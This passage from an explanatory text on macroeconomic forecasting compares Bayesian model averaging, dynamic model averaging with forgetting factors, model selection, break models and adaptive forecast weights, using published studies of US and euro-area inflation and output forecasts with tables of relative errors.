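Stock and Watson tested these methods on 131 monthly US series, forecasting nine of them from 1974 to 2003 at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. Their benchmark was an equal-weighted combination of one-predictor models, which is harder to beat than an autoregression. The table shows some of their results, converted to relative RMSE. The averaging columns use c = K² and θ = ½.

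| Outcome and horizon | Autoregression | All predictors, no shrinkage | Factor regression | Averaging, original series | Averaging, principal components | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1 month | 1.04 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production, 3 months | 1.07 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Consumer prices, 1 month | 1.03 | 1.53 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
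| Consumer prices, 3 months | 1.07 | 1.65 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.37 |

Averaging did about as well as the factor regression for industrial production one month ahead. For consumer prices, it did worse than the factor regression, the equal-weighted benchmark and even the autoregression. Across all nine outcomes and four horizons, the standard factor regression beat the benchmark in 81 percent of cases. Averaging over principal components did slightly worse than the benchmark overall, and averaging over the original series did worse than the autoregression.

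Short chains are unlikely to explain this. Stock and Watson ran MC3 for ten million steps of burn-in and a million more at each forecast date, and two different starting points gave almost identical forecasts. The number of lags doesn't explain it either. Their main averaging results used four lags of the outcome in every model. Four lags were generally preferred to twelve, though not for inflation, but the methods ranked in the same order with twelve.

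The model prior is more likely to be the problem. When Stock and Watson estimated θ from the data instead of fixing it at one half, most estimates were much lower. For unemployment and consumer prices, the principal-component version with estimated priors kept little beyond the first few components, so it behaved almost like a factor regression.

The best amount of shrinkage also depended on the variable being forecast. For industrial production three months ahead, averaging over the original series had a relative RMSE of 0.91 with c = 1 and 0.98 with c = K². For consumer prices, c = K² did better, with a relative RMSE of 1.14 compared with 1.19 for c = 1. This fits Giannone and colleagues' results for industrial production and supports their use of separate settings for selection and shrinkage.

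Bagging failed because it kept too much of the coefficients on weak predictors. Even a predictor with a t-statistic of zero keeps 28 percent of its coefficient on average, and with 130 predictors this adds a lot of noise. A stricter significance test reduced bagging's average squared error from 54 to 28 percent above the benchmark's. The result is a poor guide to machine learning in general, because bagging here combined linear regressions on principal components. Stock and Watson did not test methods such as random forests and neural networks, which can also use nonlinear relationships.

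They also did not test optimal pools or predictive-likelihood weights. The accuracy comparisons by Stock and Watson, Wright, and Kapetanios and colleagues all cover periods that end by early 2004, as do the tests of averaging against selection.

### Why is it hard to pool millions of models?

In the example with models A and B, the optimal pool looks clearly better than posterior probabilities, but it had only one weight to estimate from 100 quarters, with a standard error of about 0.08. By the usual large-sample approximation, a pool loses about half a log point for each free weight it estimates, over a future period as long as the sample. That loss is small compared with the pool's 10-point gain over the posterior, but it is already a quarter of the 2-point gain over equal weights.

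With 50 free weights, the same approximation gives a loss of 25 log points. The rule against negative weights reduces this loss by setting many weights to zero, but does not eliminate it. Kapetanios and colleagues note that estimating weights for 93 models by regression would need an infeasibly long record of past forecasts. Wright warns that weights estimated as free parameters fit the past better but forecast less well.

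A pool over all subsets of 100 predictors is much worse. The best pool can always be built from no more models than there are past outcomes, so with 100 quarters of data it would give weight to at most 100 of about 10^30 models. Those would tend to be models that forecast particular quarters well by luck.

Posterior and optimal weights also differ in how they are computed. A model's posterior weight is proportional to a number that the forecaster can calculate from that model alone, so MC3 can compare models two at a time. Predictive likelihoods and information criteria have the same property, so they can replace the marginal likelihood in the chain's acceptance rule. A model's optimal weight depends on the other models in the pool and their forecast errors. Adding one model can change every weight, and the forecaster cannot determine the weights of two models by comparing only those two.

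Equal weights don't scale up either. They work well for averaging 93 one-predictor models, but an equal-weighted average over all subsets of 100 candidate predictors would consist mostly of regressions with too many predictors, like those that forecast badly in Koop and Potter's test.

A forecaster can instead combine the approaches in two stages. The first uses posterior probabilities to average forecasts across the millions of predictor subsets, separately under each of a few priors. The second pools these averages with forecasts from a factor regression and an autoregression. The pool has only a handful of weights to estimate, and it can keep a method that is useful only some of the time. The average correlation between forecasts from Stock and Watson's 14 main methods was 0.72, so the methods may differ enough for pooling to help. When the record of past forecasts is short, equal weights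 in the pool are a sensible starting point.

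## What if the useful predictors change over time?

Ordinary Bayesian model averaging assumes that the same model, with the same coefficients, holds for the whole sample. A model's posterior probability depends on how well it predicted every past outcome, and a quarter in 1965 counts as much as last quarter. When the economy changes, a newly useful model gets little weight until its recent good predictions offset decades of poor ones.

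Suppose model A's log score is better than model B's by an average of 0.2 per quarter for 25 years. Then the economy changes, and B becomes better by the same amount. By then the odds in favour of A are about 485 million to one, so averaging keeps giving A almost all the weight, and B's weight takes another 25 years to equal A's.

Fixed coefficients cause a similar delay within each model. If a predictor's true effect falls from 1 to 0 after 30 years, a regression on the whole sample still estimates the effect at about 0.75 ten years later. This delay probably hurt the Swedish inflation forecasts described earlier.

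### How does dynamic model averaging work?

Estimating the probability of switching from each model to every other is impractical with many predictors, since even 14 predictors give 16,384 models and about 268 million such probabilities. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler published a shortcut called dynamic model averaging in 2010 and applied it to a cold rolling mill. *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (Koop and Korobilis, 2011) used it for US inflation.

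The shortcut replaces the switching probabilities with two forgetting factors, which are numbers slightly below 1. One, α, discounts each model's past forecasting record, and the other, λ, discounts old data in the coefficients. If pₖ is model k's probability after last quarter's data, each new quarter involves these steps:

1. Flatten the model probabilities by raising each to the power α and rescaling: wₖ = pₖ^α / Σ pⱼ^α.
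2. Divide the covariance matrix of each model's coefficients by λ. This makes the coefficients more uncertain, so new data can move them further.
3. Forecast with every model, and average the forecasts using the weights wₖ.
4. When the outcome y arrives, multiply each weight by the density fₖ(y) that the model gave to it, and rescale: new pₖ = wₖfₖ(y) / Σ wⱼfⱼ(y).
5. Update each model's coefficients with the Kalman filter, a standard set of formulas that moves them in proportion to the forecast error. The move is larger when the coefficients are more uncertain. Then return to step 1.

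For example, suppose models A and B have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. With α = 0.95, flattening changes them to 0.89 and 0.11. If A then gives the new outcome a density of 0.1 and B gives it 0.3, the updated probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

An outcome from j quarters ago has a weight of α^j in a model's record and λ^j in its coefficients. The table shows the effect of three forgetting factors. The last column uses the earlier example, in which A was better than B for 25 years.

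| Forgetting factor | Weight after 5 years | Weight after 10 years | Time for B to catch up with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 years |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 12 years |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 3.5 years |

The two factors deal with different kinds of change. Drifting coefficients suit gradual change, while switching between models can accommodate abrupt breaks (Cubadda, Grassi and Guardabascio, 2024, *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model*). Setting both factors to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian model averaging.

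Koop and Korobilis also let the error variance change over time, estimating it as a weighted average of past squared errors, with more weight on recent ones. Given that variance, every step has an exact formula, so the method needs no MCMC.

### Did averaging or selection forecast US inflation better?

Dynamic model selection uses the same calculations but forecasts only from the model with the largest weight wₖ, which can be a different model each quarter. Koop and Korobilis compared it with dynamic averaging in forecasting US inflation, measured by the GDP deflator and by the consumer spending deflator. They used 14 predictors, put two lags of inflation in every model, and forecast from 1970 to 2008 with the data available at each date.

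The table shows each method's RMSE relative to ordinary averaging with both factors set to 1. The figures in brackets are the gains in total log score over the same benchmark.

| Inflation measure | Quarters ahead | Averaging, both factors 0.99 | Selection, both factors 0.99 | Averaging, both factors 0.95 | Selection, both factors 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator | 1 | 0.97 (+4) | 1.01 (+7) | 0.98 (−9) | 0.94 (+13) |
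| GDP deflator | 4 | 0.96 (+6) | 0.99 (+9) | 0.92 (+1) | 0.87 (+24) |
| GDP deflator | 8 | 0.92 (+16) | 0.94 (+17) | 0.84 (+18) | 0.86 (+40) |
| Consumer spending deflator | 1 | 0.97 (+2) | 0.99 (+5) | 1.01 (−9) | 0.89 (+18) |
| Consumer spending deflator | 4 | 0.95 (+7) | 1.00 (+6) | 0.89 (+2) | 0.82 (+26) |
| Consumer spending deflator | 8 | 0.91 (+12) | 0.96 (+12) | 0.82 (+16) | 0.76 (+39) |

Averaging had the smaller RMSE in all six cases with slow forgetting, but with fast forgetting, selection had the smaller RMSE in five of the six and the better log score in all six. Koop and Korobilis suggest that selection benefits from ignoring all but one model and from switching faster when the economy changes.

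The large number of models probably matters too. If one model has a probability of 0.50 and the other 16,383 share the rest equally, flattening lowers the leading model's probability to 0.48 with α = 0.99 and to 0.38 with α = 0.95. The flattening is repeated every quarter, so fast forgetting keeps returning weight to thousands of poor models, whose forecasts enter the average but are left out under selection. A model prior that favours small models would not prevent this for long, because the prior's influence also fades with forgetting.

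Koop and Korobilis conclude that letting the model change mattered more than letting the coefficients change. Their results for selection support this: with α = 0.95 and λ = 0.99, the total log score for the GDP deflator one quarter ahead was −31, compared with −47 when they reversed the two values. For averaging, however, the reversed values gave the better log score in five of six cases, which fits the explanation that fast forgetting spreads weight over too many models.

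The useful predictors seemed to change over time. The Treasury bill rate was a good predictor of inflation one quarter ahead in the 1970s, but its inclusion probability fell sharply around 1980. A survey of households' inflation expectations became the dominant predictor after the mid-1980s. Throughout, the average model at this horizon included at most about three of the 14 predictors.

Part of the gain in log score came from the changing error variance. Koop and Korobilis also ran standard averaging with MCMC, c = T and a constant variance. For the GDP deflator one quarter ahead, standard averaging had an RMSE about 1 percent lower than dynamic averaging with both factors at 0.99, but its log score was 12 points worse.

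They also compared dynamic averaging with Federal Reserve staff forecasts of the GDP deflator up to early 2004. With both forgetting factors at 0.99, its average absolute error was 12 percent lower than the staff's one quarter ahead and 12 percent higher four quarters ahead. With both at 0.95, its error was 15 percent lower at one quarter and about equal at four, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which values would do best.

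### What does faster adaptation cost in calm periods?

When relationships are stable, discounting old data discards useful information. For a long sample with independent errors and a discount factor of λ, estimating each coefficient adds about (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) of the error variance to the expected squared forecast error. That is 0.5 percent with λ = 0.99 and 2.6 percent with λ = 0.95. If relationships were stable, a model with an intercept, two lags and two predictors would therefore have an RMSE about 5 percent higher with λ = 0.95 than with λ = 0.99.

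Korobilis's thesis, *Three Essays in Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Selection* (Korompilis-Magkas, 2010), includes an earlier version of the inflation study, with separate results for 1970–1983 and for the calmer years from 1984 to mid-2008. The table shows how each kind of forgetting changed the RMSE. The coefficient columns compare λ = 0.99 with λ = 1, keeping α at 0.99. The model columns compare α = 0.99 with α = 1, keeping the coefficients fixed.

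| Inflation measure | Quarters ahead | Coefficients, 1970–1983 | Coefficients, 1984–2008 | Models, 1970–1983 | Models, 1984–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 1 | +10% | +4% | −4% | −1% |
| Consumer prices | 4 | 0% | −2% | +1% | −11% |
| Consumer prices | 8 | −2% | −3% | −8% | −13% |
| GDP deflator | 1 | +5% | +2% | −5% | −3% |
| GDP deflator | 4 | −17% | +1% | −5% | −4% |
| GDP deflator | 8 | +3% | 0% | −9% | −7% |

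Slowly discounting the models' past performance reduced the forecast error in 11 of 12 cases, including all six in the calm period. Letting the coefficients drift made forecasts one quarter ahead 2 to 4 percent less accurate in the calm years, and the loss was even larger in the turbulent years. Drifting coefficients produced only one large gain, for forecasts four quarters ahead in the turbulent period. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow discounting than for drifting coefficients.

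These comparisons provide little evidence about how much faster forgetting harms forecasts in calm periods, because they all use factors of 0.99 or 1. The full-period results give some reason for caution, though, because averaging with both factors at 0.95 had worse log scores one quarter ahead than ordinary averaging for both inflation measures.

### How can a forecaster handle more predictors?

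The exact method updates every model every quarter. This is quick with 14 predictors, but with 30, each quarter's update would take 12 days at a thousandth of a second per model.

One way to limit the number of models is to average over groups of predictors. Koop and Korobilis (2009), in *UK Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, summarised different blocks of series, such as prices, housing and finance, in separate factors. Dynamic averaging then determines which blocks to use. Ten blocks with one factor each would give only 1,024 models, however many series they contained. But if only one housing series is useful, the forecaster has to use it through a factor that also reflects the other housing series.

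Onorante and Raftery (2018), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, keep the individual predictors but follow only a changing set of good models. Their method, dynamic Occam's window, repeats four steps each quarter:

1. Forecast by averaging over the models currently in the set.
2. Expand the set by adding every model that differs from a current member by one predictor.
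3. When the new outcome arrives, calculate the weights of all the models in the expanded set.
4. Drop every model whose weight is less than a chosen fraction of the largest weight.

A 1994 version for models that don't change over time used a fraction of 1/20, and later versions used lower fractions. A model that drops out can return if one of its neighbours stays in the set.

The program has to estimate each newly added model from the beginning of the sample. With T quarters and N models in the set, Onorante and Raftery put the total number of estimations at roughly N × T(T + 1)/2, compared with 2^K × T for the full method. For an example with 25 predictors, 45 quarters and 1,000 models, they report that their method is about 150 times faster. Their formula actually gives about 1,460 for 1,000 models and about 150 for 10,000. If N counts only the models that survive step 4, the real speedup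 is smaller than the formula implies, because the expanded set can be about ten times larger.

They tested the method on year-on-year GDP growth in the euro area from 2003 to early 2014. They estimated growth in the current quarter from current indicators, with the previous quarter's GDP already known. The 27 candidate predictors, including lags of GDP, give about 134 million possible models. They set α to 0.99 and did not discount old data when estimating the coefficients.

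| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dynamic averaging | 0.33 |
| Dynamic selection | 0.35 |
| Autoregression with two lags | 0.59 |
| Random walk | 0.67 |

The large gain over the autoregression comes partly from current information, such as industrial production and business surveys, which the autoregression does not use. The comparison between averaging and selection is fairer, and averaging was slightly better however many models Onorante and Raftery allowed in the set. They also tried letting the coefficients drift, but the coefficients overreacted to the 2008 crisis and the forecasts were worse.

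The set of models grew when forecasting became harder, especially in 2008 and 2009, but never exceeded 10,000 before expansion. By the end it contained only 186. Forecasts were almost equally accurate whether the set started with a single model with no predictors or with 100 random models.

Onorante and Raftery compared only windows of different sizes, not the full calculation over all 134 million models, so the test does not measure how much accuracy the shortcut loses. Accuracy improved until the limit reached about 10,000 models and then levelled off. Some inclusion probabilities had not settled even with 50,000 models, so for those they recommend raising the limit by a factor of 10 or 100.

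Even with a larger limit, the window can miss good models. Each expansion adds or drops only one predictor, so replacing two predictors takes at least four quarters, and at least one intermediate model must be good enough to stay in the window each quarter. Groups of correlated predictors can therefore trap the window, just as they can trap an MC3 chain. A forecaster could check for this by running both the window and the full method on about 15 predictors.

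### What if changes come as occasional breaks?

Forgetting factors discount the past at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo (2009), in *Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World*, instead estimate when changes happened. Their model is

y(t+h) = b₀(t) + Σ δⱼ bⱼ(t) xⱼ(t) + σ(t) e(t+h)

where δⱼ is 1 if predictor j is in the model and 0 if it is not. Each coefficient follows

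bⱼ(t) = bⱼ(t−1) + κⱼ(t) ηⱼ(t)

where κⱼ(t) is 1 in a quarter with a break and 0 otherwise, and ηⱼ(t) is the random size of the break. The logarithm of the error variance changes in the same way. Breaks in different coefficients and in the variance can therefore happen at different times.

At each forecast origin, the model includes or excludes a predictor for the whole sample, whereas dynamic model averaging lets inclusion change over time. If an included predictor stops being useful, its coefficient has to move close to zero. The model also has no closed-form marginal likelihood, so Groen and colleagues use the MCMC sampler whose convergence checks appeared earlier.

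Allowing for breaks made the models much smaller. Without breaks, the average model contained 15 or 16 of the 19 candidate predictors. With breaks in both the coefficients and the variance, it contained five or six for inflation in the current quarter and two or three for inflation a year later. Some of the extra predictors in the models without breaks may have captured the effects of breaks.

The forecasts used the data available at the time. The benchmark is a model by Stock and Watson that splits inflation into a drifting trend and temporary noise, and lets both variances change over time. It uses no predictors besides past inflation and is hard to beat. The table shows relative RMSEs for 1985 to mid-2011.

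| Inflation measure and quarter | Averaging, no breaks | Averaging, variance breaks | Averaging, both kinds of break | Most probable model, both kinds of break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending deflator, current | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Consumer spending deflator, one year later | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| GDP deflator, current | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 2.39 |
| GDP deflator, one year later | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.27 |

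Averaging with both kinds of break was the most accurate method in every row, although its 12 percent gain for current consumer spending inflation was not statistically significant. In a longer test starting in 1980, its year-ahead forecasts were only about as accurate as the benchmark's, with relative RMSEs of 1.00 and 0.99. Averaging without breaks did much worse, at 1.37 and 1.63.

Allowing for breaks in the variance alone improved many of the forecast distributions. Groen and colleagues measured this with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and is less sensitive to outliers than the log score. For the current GDP deflator from 1985, the version with only variance breaks scored 17 percent better than the benchmark, and the version with both kinds of break scored 5 percent better.

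Selection did badly here, unlike in Koop and Korobilis's results with fast forgetting. It had a larger RMSE than averaging in all four rows and in the test from 1980. One reason may be that the sampler could not identify the best model reliably. In the full sample, the two most probable models for the current GDP deflator had estimated probabilities of 0.69 and 0.66 percent, a difference of only three draws out of the 10,000 kept.

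### Can a forecaster avoid choosing one speed?

No single forgetting factor suits both a stable decade and a sudden break. A forecaster can treat versions of a model with different factors as separate models and weight them by their recent forecasting records. Cubadda, Grassi and Guardabascio do this for the coefficients and the error variance, and for the number of common components. They forecast US GDP, consumer prices and the policy interest rate from 1972 to mid-2023 and report promising results. Allowing five possible values of λ multiplies the number of models by five, which adds to the computing.

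Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, generalise how forecasters discount models' records. Dynamic model averaging uses log scores as the record, but their framework accepts any loss function, so a forecaster who cares about squared errors can weight the models by those instead. It also discounts at more than one level. For example, a forecaster can average the models with each of several forgetting factors, then weight those averages by their own discounted records. The weights can then change slowly in calm periods and quickly after a break. In several macroeconomic examples, they found that the framework often beat more complex techniques.

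### How did adaptive methods handle the inflation of 2021 to 2023?

The inflation surge was difficult for methods that react slowly. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) builds intervals around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts, using quantiles that respond slowly to new errors. These intervals generally beat the benchmarks from 2013 to 2019, but from 2020 to 2023 the inflation intervals did worse at all but the shortest horizon, partly because they were already narrow and widened too slowly.

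Adaptive weights did better in a recent test. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) combines three inflation forecasts, one from microdata, one from macroeconomic series and one from past inflation alone. The method, Fixed Share, updates the weights by recent accuracy but always returns a little weight to every forecast, so no weight falls to zero. Before 2020, the microdata forecast was worse than the one from past inflation at every horizon, and the combination relied mainly on past inflation. Afterwards, the combination shifted towards the microdata forecast.

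Before 2020, the combination was about as accurate as the forecast from past inflation, and after that it was more accurate at every horizon. Adaptation therefore did little harm in the calm period. But the method combined only three forecasts, and returning weight to two poor forecasts does much less harm than returning it to thousands of poor models.

Adaptive weights can respond only after a model has started to make errors. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) re-estimated several forecasting models on each monthly edition of FRED-MD from January to September 2021. The machine learning models initially forecast inflation near 3 percent and did not raise their short-term forecasts until the May edition. Even then, they predicted a rapid return to pre-pandemic inflation.

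Forecasts that deliberately treated 2021 as similar to the 1970s were high from the start. In one version, 34 of 56 choices of comparison period gave average forecasts between 5.5 and 8.5 percent. The researchers already knew that inflation had surged when they chose the 1970s, which makes the choice less impressive. But the same approach also came within half a percentage point of actual inflation when they applied it to the surge of 1979.

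A weakness of forgetting factors is that they always give recent data the most weight, even when older data are more relevant. In 2021, a quarterly observation from 1979 would have kept about 18 percent of its original weight with a factor of 0.99, but only about 0.02 percent with a factor of 0.95. A forecaster who had adapted quickly to four decades of fairly low inflation would have discarded nearly all the evidence from the last comparable surge in inflation.
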